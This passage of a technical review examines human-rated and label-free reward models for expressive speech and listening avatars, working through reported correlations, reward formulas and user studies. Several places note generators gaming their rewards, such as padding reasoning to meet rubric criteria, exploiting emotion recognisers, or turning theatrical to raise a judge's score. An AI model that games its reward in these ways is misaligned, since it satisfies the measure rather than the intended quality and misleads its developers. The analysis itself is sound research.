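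On 1.45 hours of speech from stories it had not trained on, the finished judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72, which accounts for about half of the variance in the human scores. Of the judge's scores, 70.8 per cent were within one point of the human score, but this is a loose standard because one point is a fifth of the scale. If human scores were spread evenly from 0 to 5, a program that always answered 2.5 would be within one point 40 per cent of the time.

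| Version of the judge | Correlation with human scores | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, untrained for this task | 0.09 | 28.8% |
| Trained on the human scores | 0.45 | 48.5% |
| Also trained on descriptions of speech | 0.53 | 56.6% |
| With the planner added | 0.61 | 64.1% |
| With written reasoning added | 0.40 | 49.1% |
| With more weight on the audio added | 0.61 | 64.1% |
| With some training examples that omit the reasoning | 0.64 | 67.3% |
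| With GRPO added (the full judge) | 0.72 | 70.8% |

The fall to 0.40 shows how easily a speech judge can stop judging the speech itself. Once the model writes out its reasoning, it relies more on that text and less on the recording. Wang and colleagues corrected this with learned weights that increase the model's attention to the audio.

The ten other models that Wang and colleagues tested did much worse. With the story text in the prompt, none exceeded a correlation of 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro reached only 0.17. With CEAEval's plans in place of the story, the best model, Qwen3-Omni, reached 0.36. None of these models had trained on the human scores, so the 0.45 in the table is a fairer baseline. The rest of the method raised the correlation by 0.27 over that baseline.

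### How much the story contributes

The full judge reaches a correlation of 0.61 with no surrounding text. Five lines of context raise it to 0.69, ten to 0.71 and fifteen to 0.72. The judge can therefore achieve most of its agreement from the recording and the words of the line alone.

This may be because nearly all the recordings are performances by people who knew the story, so few of them can be badly wrong for the scene. Much of the difference between a 3 and a 4 may come from the quality of the acting, which a listener can partly judge without knowing the plot. A model in training makes cruder mistakes, and the 0.72 is little evidence of how well the judge would catch them. Mismatched contexts, as in the GENEA challenges, would be a more direct test, but the experiments always use the right story and vary only how much of it the judge gets.

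For the other models, more text often made results worse. Voxtral-Mini, for example, rose from 0.20 without context to 0.33 with five lines, then fell to 0.22 with fifteen. Fifteen lines can exceed 1,200 characters, and Wang and colleagues think this much text crowds out the audio. The planner avoids the problem by reducing the story to four short items.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the planner is limited by working only from text. If the previous speaker said "congratulations" sarcastically, the written word looks sincere, and the plan for the reply may be wrong.

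### Matching the spread of listeners' votes

In *Conversational Voice Aesthetic Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Listeners*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give their model the preceding speaker's voice. They took short exchanges from recorded English conversations and made two synthetic versions of each reply, one that cloned the speaker's voice and one in a designed style. About ten listeners labelled each version's emotion, warmth and confidence, and how calm or intense it was. The model predicts these labels, along with measurable qualities such as pitch and pace.

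CEAEval's judge trains on a single score for each line, so it has no way to learn where listeners would disagree. Jiang and colleagues wanted to keep that information. They first trained their model on 30,000 examples labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro, then used GRPO on 1,500 human-labelled replies. For each reply the model gives 16 answers. In the most successful version of their reward for matching the votes, answer $i$ with label $c_i$ earns

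$$r_i=\min\!\left(\frac{p(c_i)}{\tilde{q}(c_i)},\,5\right),\qquad \tilde{q}(c_i)=\frac{n(c_i)}{15+K}$$

where $p(c_i)$ is the share of listeners who chose that label, $n(c_i)$ is how many of the 16 answers contain it, and $K$ is the number of different labels that listeners or the model used. The quantity $\tilde{q}$ is a smoothed estimate of how often the model's other answers use the label. The formula comes from the KL divergence between the listeners' votes and the model's answers.

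Suppose six listeners call a voice warm and four call it moderate, while the model answers "warm" 14 times and "moderate" twice. Each "warm" earns $0.6/(14/17)\approx 0.73$, and each "moderate" earns $0.4/(2/17)=3.4$, so training makes "moderate" more common. When the model answers "warm" ten times and "moderate" six times, the rewards are 1.02 and 1.13, which are close enough that little correction remains.

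If the reward for each answer is the share of listeners who agree with it, "warm" always gets 0.6 and "moderate" 0.4, so the model does best by answering "warm" every time. Jiang and colleagues also tried this reward, as well as one that counts only the majority label.

| Reward for the listeners' labels | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 58.9% | 43.5% |
| Agreement with the majority | 76.7% | 47.0% |
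| Share of listeners who agree | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Match to the spread of votes | 69.6% | 50.1% |
| One listener against the others | 60.8% | 43.5% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the majority label. For each label, macro-F1 combines the share of cases the model finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. It then averages across labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Matching the spread lowers accuracy by eight points and raises macro-F1 by 2.5 points. The difference is clearest for emotion, where most replies sound neutral and a model can be right 88 per cent of the time while recognising little besides neutral replies.

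Which version is better depends on the use. The majority's answer is probably better for labeling an archive. A developer training a voice assistant has more reason to want the spread of answers, because a tone that six people find warm and four find cold is riskier than one that all ten find moderately warm. Both versions agree with the majority more often than a single listener does, but this is not very surprising, since one listener's answer is a noisy predictor of what ten will say.

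The Conversational Voice Aesthetic Model describes how a voice sounds in a conversation but doesn't score whether that sound is appropriate. For example, "warm and confident" may accurately describe a reply that should have been hesitant. To score appropriateness, a developer would have to compare the description with something like CEAEval's plan.

### Which judges have trained a generator

Wang and colleagues did not train a speech generator with CEAEval, and Jiang and colleagues leave this use of their model to future work. Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025) present *WavReward* as a reward model for spoken dialogue, but they do not seem to have trained a speech generator with it either.

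WavReward scores a spoken reply in the context of what the user said. To create its training data, GPT-4 wrote three replies to each remark, speech synthesisers voiced them, and five experts checked the results. A reply scores 5 if its content and tone are both right, 3 if the content is right but the tone is wrong, and 1 if it is irrelevant. For instance, if a user is crying after criticism from a boss, a slow, gentle reply is right. The score therefore explicitly includes how well a reply fits the situation, as defined by GPT-4 and the experts' corrections.

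The judge gave the correct score for 91.5 per cent of such dialogues. Its accuracy fell to 74.3 per cent on those where the user's feelings were only implied, which are the closest to everyday tact. On 120 recordings of real people talking to two voice assistants, its accuracy was 80.8 per cent. One assistant gave mostly poor replies and the other mostly good ones, so a judge could have done fairly well just by telling the two apart.

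Zhang and colleagues used SpeechJudge in training a small text-to-speech model, comparing several ways of improving it. DPO on their human-labelled pairs raised the model's naturalness by 0.16 points in a listening test. The gain was 0.21 when the judge relabelled another set of pairs, and 0.25 when it scored the model's own new outputs during training. The margins of error are around 0.1, so the order of the three is uncertain, but for naturalness, the only quality these results cover, training with the judge worked at least about as well as training on the human labels.

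*GSRM* comes closest to training on appropriateness. Its raters scored how strong the expression was separately from how well it suited the conversation and the words. They also scored overall human-likeness, which the judge predicted with a correlation of 0.40 on familiar kinds of speech and 0.47 on dialogues from a different system. Shen and colleagues treat 0.53, the correlation between the average ratings of two random halves of the raters, as the upper limit. The real limit is higher because each half is noisy. By the standard correction, a judge that predicted the true average perfectly would correlate with the full set of ratings at about 0.83.

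They then trained a speech model on a reward that combined the judge's scores for several qualities of the voice and the words. When new raters compared it with the original model, the trained model won 82 per cent of the time and lost 12 per cent on naturalness, and won 74 per cent on tone. Unlike the earlier raters, the new raters were not asked whether the expression suited the conversation. During training, the judge received the spoken reply and its transcript. If it did not also receive the user's speech, it could only have judged whether the tone suited the reply's own words.

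| Judge | Question behind the score | Situation it receives | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEAEval, by Wang and colleagues | Does the delivery fit the story? | Up to 15 lines of text, as a plan | None |
| Voice aesthetic model, by Jiang and colleagues | How does the voice sound? | The previous speaker's turn | None |
| WavReward, by Ji and colleagues | Are the content and tone right? | The user's spoken turn | None reported |
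| SpeechJudge, by Zhang and colleagues | Which reading is more natural? | None | Yes; naturalness rose by about 0.25 points |
| GSRM, by Shen and colleagues | How human-like is the speech, and does its expression fit? | Dialogue when people rated it; reply and transcript in the reward stage | Yes; preferred for naturalness in 82% of comparisons |

### Evaluating with a judge and optimising against it

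A judge's bias changes the speech itself only when a generator trains on the judge's scores. *M5-TTS* (2026) uses a judge called VoiceJudge to compare two finished speech systems, and the judge picks the same winner in 92.6 per cent of cases when the order of the recordings is reversed. If VoiceJudge favoured slow speech, for example, it might pick the wrong winner, but neither system would change. A generator trained on its scores would learn to speak more slowly, because that would raise its reward.

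A judge can be less reliable at selecting outputs than its accuracy suggests, even when the selection is mild. Zhang and colleagues had a speech model produce 100 readings of each text, used SpeechJudge to pick the best, and asked people to compare it with a random reading. Although SpeechJudge agrees with people on 77.2 per cent of benchmark pairs, people preferred its pick only 43.0 per cent of the time. They preferred the random reading 30.2 per cent of the time, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

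A rough calculation shows how far apart these results are. If the judge's scores and people's opinions are both normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, the judge orders a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so 77.2 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.75. The reading the judge scores highest out of 100 is on average $2.5\rho$ standard deviations better than a typical one, as people judge it. With a correlation of 0.75, people should prefer it well over 90 per cent of the time. Leaving out ties, they preferred it 59 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12.

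The true figure is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that people's choices contain no noise. The benchmark was also easier than the conditions a reward has to work under, since it included only pairs on which all annotators agreed, and many of those came from different speech systems. GRPO compares outputs of one model for one input, which differ much less than outputs of two systems do. *REAL* (2026), a newer judge of lifelike speech that outperforms SpeechJudge, shows the same pattern. Its training improved accuracy by 16 points on pairs with obvious differences and by 11 on pairs with subtle differences between strong systems.

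Training goes further than selection because it can move the model towards outputs unlike any the judge learned from. *No Verifiable Reward For Prosody* (2025) reports that using GRPO to reward transcription accuracy, a sensible measure of intelligibility, reduced errors but made the speech monotone. DPO on a few hundred new human-labelled pairs in each round remedied this. Emotion recognisers used as rewards have also proved exploitable.

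Another approach is to change the criteria as the model improves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) do this for question answering, using a judge that checks each answer's reasoning against a list of criteria. Once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion no longer separates better answers from worse ones, so they drop it and generate harder criteria. They also had to penalise length, because a model can satisfy more criteria by padding its reasoning. For appropriateness, new criteria would still need to be checked against human judgments, because a judge that generates its own standards of tact may drift away from people's standards.

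If someone trains a generator on CEAEval's scale, the generator could raise its score by becoming theatrical, even in scenes where the plan calls for very little expression. The description of a top score includes vivid delivery, and the judge was trained mostly on performances by skilled actors. The judge might score theatrical delivery lower in those scenes, as its annotators presumably would. Wang and colleagues advise against using automatic scores as the sole basis for decisions.

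## Rewards for expressiveness that need no human labels

All the judges described above depend on human ratings or corrections. *Avatar Forcing* trains its listener without collecting any, as do Jin and colleagues. Both call their method alignment, but the training signal comes from recordings and generated movement that nobody judged. *Avatar Forcing* justifies this choice by arguing that a reward for interaction would have to weigh the avatar's speech, the user's speech and movement, and the resulting video all at once, which it considers difficult even for people.

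### Rejecting a model that ignores the user

*Avatar Forcing* generates head movement from the avatar's own speech, the user's voice and the user's facial movement, with a delay of about half a second. After the main training, it builds preference pairs for DPO. The preferred reaction, $y_w$, is what the recorded person did. The rejected one, $y_l$, comes from a separate talking-head model that receives only the avatar's own audio. If the user bursts out laughing while the avatar is silent, the recorded person may grin, but the talking-head model receives only silence. When the avatar speaks, both reactions have suitable lip movements, so the main difference between them should be the response to the user.

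The model continues its original training alongside the preference training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DF}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DF}}$ is the error from the main training run, in which the model predicts the direction from random noise to the recorded movement. A model of this kind can't easily report the probability of a finished movement, which ordinary DPO requires, so the developers use prediction errors instead. Let $e_\theta(y)$ be the model's error in predicting the direction towards $y$, and $e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ the error of a frozen copy. Then

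$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)-e_\theta(y_w))-(e_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)-e_\theta(y_l))\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The loss falls when the model gets better at predicting the real reaction or worse at predicting the other one. The developers set $\beta$ to 1,000, so once the quantity in square brackets reaches 0.005, $\sigma$ is 0.993 and the loss can barely fall further. The main run had taken two million steps, but they stopped this one after 5,000 because more brought no improvement.

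In an ideal case one can work out which reward these pairs contain. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a person reacts with $y$ in context $x$, and $q(y\mid a)$ the probability that the talking-head model does so given only the avatar's audio $a$. If an observer sees one reaction from each source, in random order, the probability that $y_1$ is the real one is

$$\frac{p(y_1\mid x)\,q(y_2\mid a)}{p(y_1\mid x)\,q(y_2\mid a)+p(y_2\mid x)\,q(y_1\mid a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{q(y_1\mid a)}-\log\frac{p(y_2\mid x)}{q(y_2\mid a)}\right)$$

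This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward $r(x,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid a)}$. The reward is high for reactions that people give in this situation but that the talking-head model, which is unaware of the user, rarely produces. It therefore depends on context, as a reward for appropriateness must. A grin after news of a death would normally score badly, because people rarely grin then. But because the reward depends on a ratio, an odd reaction can also score well if the talking-head model produces it even more rarely than people do.

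The ratio can also push a model past real behaviour. Suppose that in some situation people keep still 70 per cent of the time and react 30 per cent of the time, while the talking-head model keeps still 90 per cent of the time. If a model already matches people, training it with this reward and $\beta=1$ in the KL-penalised objective would make it react 62 per cent of the time. (The 1,000 above isn't comparable, because it multiplies prediction errors, not log-probabilities.) The $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DF}}$ term counteracts this by pulling the model back towards the recordings.

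Another weakness of the pairs is that the preferred reaction is always real and the rejected one is always synthetic. The model can therefore lower the loss by learning any difference between real and synthetic reactions, including how smoothly the head turns. Using a real reaction to a different moment as the rejected example would remove this difference, but it would also teach the model to undervalue reactions that suit almost any remark, such as a quiet nod.

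### More reactive than before

The preference stage strongly affected how closely the avatar's movement follows the user's. Each synchrony gap below is the difference between the user's correlation with the avatar and the user's correlation with the real listener.

| Version, tested on RealTalk | Synchrony gap, expression | Synchrony gap, head pose | Variance of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOAT, a talking-head model | 0.054 | 0.182 | 2.778 |
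| INFP, an earlier interactive model | 0.035 | 0.064 | 1.638 |
| *Avatar Forcing* before the preference stage | 0.042 | 0.146 | 1.408 |
| *Avatar Forcing* after it | 0.003 | 0.036 | 1.734 |
| Real people | 0 | 0 | 1.658 |

Lip synchronisation hardly changed, as the developers had intended. The avatar moved slightly more than real people do, as one would expect if the preference term overshoots.

FLOAT's variance is harder to reconcile with the developers' explanation. They describe the rejected reactions as under-expressive, yet FLOAT, the type of model that produced them, generates far more movement than the people in the recordings show. The figures cover both talking and listening, so FLOAT's output may be animated during talking and stiff during listening. The pairs differ in more than the amount of movement, and they seem to teach the model to use visual and audio input from the user.

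A reward based on the synchrony gap is closer to appropriateness than a reward for movement would be, but it can't measure whether the reactions fit. For example, a user might smile at a joke and later smile bravely while talking about an illness. A tactful listener would return only the first smile. An avatar that returned only the second could have the same overall correlation with the user's face as the listener, and so a gap of zero.

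The developers also asked 42 people to compare *Avatar Forcing* with INFP on 12 sets of videos. Over 80 per cent of the overall preferences went to *Avatar Forcing*. The developers rebuilt INFP themselves because its code isn't public. The study didn't include *Avatar Forcing* without the preference stage, and the two models differ in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the preference pairs. The table does suggest that the pairs helped, since the model was behind INFP on all three measures before the preference stage.

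Participants answered five questions about reactiveness, richness of movement, lip synchronisation, non-verbal behaviour such as nodding and eye contact, and overall preference. Reactiveness (how well the avatar reacts to the user's voice and movement) is closest to appropriateness, but a participant could take it to mean either fitting reactions or merely visible ones. The developers gave participants a sample test with an answer sheet to make their answers more consistent, which may also have taught them what the developers considered a good reaction.

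### A reward for matching the recording

Jin and colleagues first train GDPO-Listener on 718 hours of recorded conversation by flow matching. They then use reinforcement learning with an explicit reward to adjust its behaviour on the frames where the avatar is listening.

The system describes a head by six groups of parameters, for expression, jaw, neck, eyelids, gaze and overall rotation. Let $M_i$ be the recorded movement of group $i$ over a clip and $\hat{M}_i$ the generated movement. Jin and colleagues define four penalties and combine them in a weighted sum. Written as a reward, with $s$ for standard deviation, $\mu$ for the average and $\nabla$ for the change from frame to frame, this amounts to

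$$R_i=-\Big[w_1\big|s(\hat{M}_i)-s(M_i)\big|+w_2\big|s(\nabla\hat{M}_i)-s(\nabla M_i)\big|+w_3\big|\mu(\hat{M}_i)-\mu(M_i)\big|+w_4\sum_{l}\big\lVert\hat{M}_{l,i}-M_{l,i}\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $l$ runs over the frames and the $w$'s are weights, whose values the paper does not give. The first two terms compare how widely the head moves and how much its speed varies. The third compares its average position. The last is the familiar squared error.

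Every term compares the output with the reference recording, and an exact copy gets the highest possible reward, zero. The formula penalises too much movement as heavily as too little, so it makes a listener livelier only where the recorded person was livelier than the model. It also still includes the squared error, though with less emphasis. The formula therefore doesn't support Jin and colleagues' claims that their rewards maximise diversity and expressive movement and that they have abandoned trajectory matching.

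The reward depends little on timing. Suppose the recorded listener nods once. A still head loses points on all four terms. A head that makes the same nod two seconds late loses nothing on the first three, because its range, speed and average position over the clip match the recording. But its squared error is twice that of the still head, since it misses the real nod and adds another where there was none. So the only term that depends on timing gives a still head a better score than a late nod. Jin and colleagues give that term less weight, which helps to restore movement but also reduces the penalty for a late nod.

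A version of the averaging problem also remains. The model doesn't know how much the recorded listener moved, so its best single guess under an absolute difference is the median. If three out of five people barely move after a remark and the other two nod vigorously, the first two terms favour barely moving. They can correct a model that moves less than the typical listener, but they don't encourage the rarer, stronger reaction.

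### Noise in the sampling

The noise that Jin and colleagues add to each generation step does more than make the four reactions in a group differ. Group comparison raises the probability of the steps that led to better-than-average reactions, so training needs to know that probability. Without the noise, each step would have one possible outcome, and the probability of the finished movement would be expensive to compute. With it, a step becomes:

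$$m_{t+\Delta t}=m_t+\Delta t\,v_\theta(m_t)+\sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $m_t$ is the partly generated movement at time $t$, $v_\theta$ is the direction the model predicts, $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, and the constant $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Each step now has a normal distribution around the predicted position, so its probability is easy to calculate.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach for image generation. It also adjusts the predicted direction so that the noisy process produces the same range of outputs as the original. Jin and colleagues leave out this correction to save computation. With their settings, four steps and $\sigma=0.5$, each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the noise from the final step is never removed. The reactions scored during training may therefore be a little more restless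 than those of the finished model, which runs without the noise. If so, some of the movement that earned the reward in training would be missing from the finished model's reactions.

*Neighbor GRPO* (2025) creates variety by making small changes to the starting noise. It keeps the steps deterministic and uses the distances between the resulting paths in place of step probabilities.

Following *GDPO* (2026), Jin and colleagues convert each of the six rewards to a relative score before combining them, so that large head movements don't outweigh eyelid movements. They also keep a small KL penalty. Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest this could matter for a one-to-many task. When they trained an image model on a reward for human preference without the penalty, image quality held up but the variety of images collapsed. Jin and colleagues don't report how much their listener's reactions vary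 when it responds to the same moment several times.

### What the reward changed

GDPO-Listener's main measures compare how much speed varies in generated and real movement of the upper face, head and jaw. Smaller differences are better. DualTalk is an earlier regression model for two-way conversation.

| Version, tested on Seamless Interaction | Upper face, listening | Head, listening | Jaw, listening | Upper face, speaking |
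|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualTalk | 43.58 | 10.71 | 2.02 | 37.46 |
| *Learning to Listen* | 25.95 | 2.18 | 1.14 | 53.03 |
| GDPO-Listener without the reward stage | 28.03 | 2.15 | 1.09 | 39.54 |
| GDPO-Listener without text prompts | 22.89 | 2.11 | 0.87 | 33.02 |
| GDPO-Listener | 18.85 | 1.90 | 0.87 | 22.45 |

The reward stage cut the upper-face difference by a third. Without it, the system was about level with *Learning to Listen*, which is four years older. On clips where the recorded people moved a lot, the full system scored 22.56 for the upper face while listening, compared with 44.77 for *Learning to Listen* and 55.94 for DualTalk, so it did not simply learn to match quiet listeners.

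However, these measures are nearly identical to the second term of the reward, so lower values show that the model learned what it was trained to do, but not that people would find its reactions more fitting or even notice the change. The upper face also improved more in speaking (43 per cent) than in listening, although the reward applied only to listening frames. This suggests that the stage made the face livelier in general and did not specifically teach the model how to respond to a partner.

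Only the text prompts address context directly. Jin and colleagues write that these prompts guarantee appropriate feedback, but this holds only if the prompts themselves are appropriate, which whoever writes them must judge.

The dataset's prompts come from Qwen3-VL, a model that describes images. It sees eight frames of the listener's own clip and describes the expression in one sentence. It is instructed to avoid the word "neutral" and to find a subtle emotion even in a mostly still face. If the test prompts were made the same way, as seems likely, the system received a description of the reaction it was supposed to produce. The version without prompts would then be the fairer comparison with earlier systems. Its score of 22.89 still beats theirs, but by a smaller margin.

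### Asking about liveliness

Jin and colleagues had 27 native English speakers watch a conversation partner next to three avatars, each from a different system, and pick the best avatar on four criteria.

| Question | GDPO-Listener | DualTalk | *Learning to Listen* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lip synchronisation | 70.4% | 27.8% | 1.9% |
| Naturalness | 64.4% | 30.0% | 5.6% |
| Liveliness | 82.2% | 17.0% | 0.7% |
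| Diversity | 77.4% | 20.4% | 2.2% |

None of the four questions asked about appropriateness. Participants could have answered them without knowing what the partner was saying, though they did have to check that the avatar's lips stayed still when it wasn't its turn to speak. The study defined naturalness as smooth, human-like movement without shaking. For diversity, participants looked for continuously varied movement "rather than holding the same expression", so a listener who kept a steady, serious face throughout a sad story would lose. *REALM* (2026), another listener model, is based on the observation that a speaker's activity does not always call for a change in the listener's movement.

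Blinking is the first example in the definition of liveliness. GDPO-Listener controls the eyelids, whereas Jin and colleagues say that the earlier systems can't blink. Some of its 82.2 per cent may therefore come from the richer description of the face rather than from the reward. A comparison with a version without the reward stage would have settled this, but the study did not include one. The videos also mixed speaking with listening, so the ratings don't apply to listening alone.

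Liao and colleagues did ask about context in their evaluation of GLARE. Twenty-three students heard the speaker, read the transcript, and judged whether each of 165 reactions looked natural, suited the context and came at a plausible time. They considered nods appropriate in 97.5 per cent of judgements but laughs in only 83.6 per cent. The study included no other system and no real listeners, and participants judged only reactions that a detector had found, so failing to react was not penalised. Still, it shows that asking about context is practical, and that a strong reaction may be harder to get right than a mild one.

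### Cheap signals and their limits

Rewards without human labels have several advantages. Chen and colleagues' method needs 20 human ratings for each training pair, while *Avatar Forcing* can make a pair from any recorded clip by running a talking-head model. GDPO-Listener's reward gives every generated reaction six separate scores, which carry more information than a single choice between two clips. Neither signal is affected by a rater's mood or by how attractive the avatar is. Both target a real fault in their base models, which moved too little. *Avatar Forcing*'s base model also responded too weakly to the user.

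Other methods also increase movement with little extra effort. Both systems use classifier-free guidance, in which the model predicts a direction with and without the context and then exaggerates the difference. Jin and colleagues report that raising the guidance scale from 1 to 4 makes reactions much more vivid without retraining. Liao and colleagues added a supervised loss that teaches GLARE when six types of reaction occur, using labels that an automatic detector produced and people then checked. Variation in movement rose from 1.86 to 2.90, and the reactions matched the recorded ones better in type and timing. When they instead gave the model information about the speaker's tone of voice, variation rose to 2.21 but the timing of reactions got worse.

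Chen and colleagues are only partly right to object that *Avatar Forcing* relies on "synthetic proxy data" and so can't capture the subtleties of social norms and emotional expectations. The preferred half of every pair is a real person's reaction, and people in conversation mostly follow the norms of their setting, so a model that learns from these reactions also learns some tact.

The pairs include no reaction identified as tactless. Teaching a model the difference between a sympathetic smile and an amused one would require pairs that contain both, but *Avatar Forcing* contrasts each real reaction only with one from a model that can't perceive the user. It also always marks the recorded reaction as preferred, even if the listener smirks at someone's bad news, whereas Chen and colleagues' annotators could rank the recording last. GDPO-Listener does compare several of its own reactions with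 each other, but it scores them by their resemblance to one recording, so it would also favor a smirk if the recorded listener smirked.

Chen and colleagues have not tested their objection directly, because their user study did not include *Avatar Forcing*. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one on automatic pairs and the other on human preferences, and then ask new raters which reactions suit the speaker. The test should include mismatched speakers as a control.

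## How rewarding expressiveness can reduce appropriateness

After training on human preferences, Chen and colleagues' listener became livelier and received higher ratings for appropriateness, but it had started out flatter than real people. Rewarding expressiveness can help a model that starts out flat, then harm it later. A simple example with invented numbers shows how.

### The same push in every situation

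Let a single number, $y$, stand for the intensity of a reaction, from about 0 for a blank face to about 1 for the strongest reaction a person would normally give. Before the reward stage, intensity has a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The developer then adds a reward of $wy$, where $w$ is the value of one unit of intensity. The solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the original distribution by $e^{wy/\beta}$, and completing the square gives

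$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-m)^2}{2v}+\frac{wy}{\beta}\right)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(y-m-\frac{wv}{\beta}\big)^2}{2v}\right)$$

This is another normal distribution with the same variance, but its mean is higher by $wv/\beta$. Like the earlier bonus for broad grins, this reward ignores the speaker, so the mean rises by the same amount in both good and bad moments.

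Now suppose that the fitting intensity is 0.8 after good news and 0.2 after bad news, that the two are equally common, and that a flat model reacts at 0.3 to both. The table gives the squared distance between the model's average intensity and the fitting one. (Individual reactions scatter around the average, which adds $v$ to every figure and changes none of the comparisons.)

| Shift | Model's average intensity | Misfit, good news | Misfit, bad news | Mean misfit |
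|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

A modest push toward expressiveness reduces the mean misfit, but a stronger one raises it above its starting value. Reactions to bad news get worse with even a small push, because the flat model was already slightly too lively for them. At a shift of 0.4, the mean misfit is back where it started, but the model has gone from being too flat in some reactions to being too lively in others, which most people would probably mind more. A developer who tracked only the mean would conclude that nothing had changed.

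For a shift of $s$, the mean misfit is $0.09+(s-0.2)^2$, where 0.09 is the variance of the intensities that fit the two situations. A reward that ignores context can correct the model's overall level of expression, but it can't reduce the variance term.

The best shift also depends on the mix of situations in the test. If good news makes up 90 per cent of the clips, a shift of 0.44 minimises the mean misfit. The mean then falls from 0.226 to 0.032, even though the misfit after bad news rises from 0.01 to 0.29.

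Squared misfit penalizes too much and too little expression equally, but in the study by Lee and colleagues, people tolerated understated robot gestures better than exaggerated ones. If overshooting counts double, the best shift in the original example drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and a shift of 0.2 is no better than leaving the model unchanged.

Under this formula, the shift is smaller when $v$ is smaller. Suppose the flat model's reactions vary a good deal after good news ($v=0.05$) but very little after bad news ($v=0.005$). With $w/\beta=10$, the reward shifts reactions by 0.5 after good news and 0.05 after bad news. A model that has learned from imitation to be reliably restrained in sad situations will therefore keep most of that restraint, at least while the KL penalty remains effective.

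The example assumes that reactions have a strength but no particular emotion, that the developer can measure that strength perfectly, and that the variety of reactions stays the same. Each assumption can fail in real systems, and the evidence for each failure comes from a different source.

### Strong expression of the wrong emotion

The words of a line can suggest the wrong way to say it. *LibriQuote* (Michel, Epure and Cerisara, 2025), a collection of character speech from audiobooks, gives the example of a character who says "It's so good!" The exclamation mark suggests a raised voice, but the narration says he whispered it.

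Michel and colleagues used such lines to test four speech systems. Each system received a stretch of neutral narration, so that it could copy the reader's voice, and then spoke a character's line. In one of the systems, IndexTTS2, a language model estimates from the text how likely each of seven emotions is, and a speech model then speaks the line based on those estimates. The language model normally receives only the line, but in a second version they gave it the surrounding passage instead.

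Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 201 lines from 1 to 5 on how well the delivery suited the passage. It also chose between each synthetic line and the human recording, with ties counting as half a win. People rated the expressiveness of 30 lines relative to the recordings on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Reader | Fit to the passage (Gemini) | Wins against the recording (Gemini) | Expressiveness compared with the recording (people) |
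|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur human readers | 3.55 | – | 0 |
| SparkTTS | 2.94 | 38% | −0.97 |
| F5-TTS | 2.95 | 31% | −0.98 |
| MaskGCT | 2.94 | 28% | −0.98 |
| IndexTTS2, line only | 3.33 | 46% | 0.25 |
| IndexTTS2, with the passage | 3.45 | 54% | 0.03 |

On average, expressiveness and fit go together across systems, since the three flat systems fit worst. But while listening to the samples, Michel and colleagues noticed that IndexTTS2 sometimes spoke with a very strong emotion that had nothing to do with the story. They therefore sorted every system's lines by whether the emotion was appropriate, too weak, wrong or the opposite of what was appropriate. Of the four systems, IndexTTS2 had the largest share of appropriate emotions, but also the largest share of wrong or opposite ones. The flatter systems made fewer of these mistakes because they expressed less emotion overall.

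Supplying the passage greatly reduced the wrong and opposite emotions. The average gains in the table are less certain, because the fit scores have margins of error of about 0.2, but they are in the same direction. Fit also improved without any increase in expressiveness.

A small extension of the model explains why context helps. Suppose a line calls for an emotion of strength $f$. The system picks the right emotion with probability $p$ and the opposite one otherwise, and expresses whichever it picked with strength $s$. The expected squared misfit is

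$$p\,(f-s)^2+(1-p)\,(f+s)^2=f^2+s^2-2(2p-1)\,f s$$

which is lowest at $s=(2p-1)f$. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time should express 60 per cent of the emotion that the line calls for. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, it can go up to 80 per cent. If it is guessing, it should speak flatly.

The same arithmetic favoured a motionless head over a nod or a shake, although in that case either reaction would have been fine. When only one emotion fits and the system can't tell which, holding back limits the harm. Rewarding expressiveness raises $s$ without raising $p$. Giving the system better context raises $p$, which makes a larger $s$ safe.

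The study does not show what such a reward would do in practice, because Michel and colleagues tested IndexTTS2 as released and did not train any model on a reward. Their evidence on fit comes from two Gemini models. One wrote explanations of its scores, and the other sorted the lines by reading those explanations without hearing the speech. The human raters judged only expressiveness and naturalness. Michel and colleagues recommend using the automatic scores mainly to compare systems.

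The scale Gemini uses to rate fit would also make a risky reward. Its instructions assign a 1 to speech that expresses no emotion, a 2 to an emotion that doesn't match the passage, a 4 to a matching emotion that is too weak and a 5 to a natural, perfectly matching one. So a furious reading of a tender line scores higher than a flat reading of it. A system that gets seven lines in ten exactly right and gives the other three the wrong emotion would average 4.1, while one that always chooses the right emotion but expresses it too weakly would average 4.0. A model trained on this scale would learn to express strong emotions even when they might be wrong, as long as they were wrong less than a third of the time. The instructions do tell Gemini not to reward exaggeration unless it suits the passage, but an emotion can be wrong without being exaggerated.

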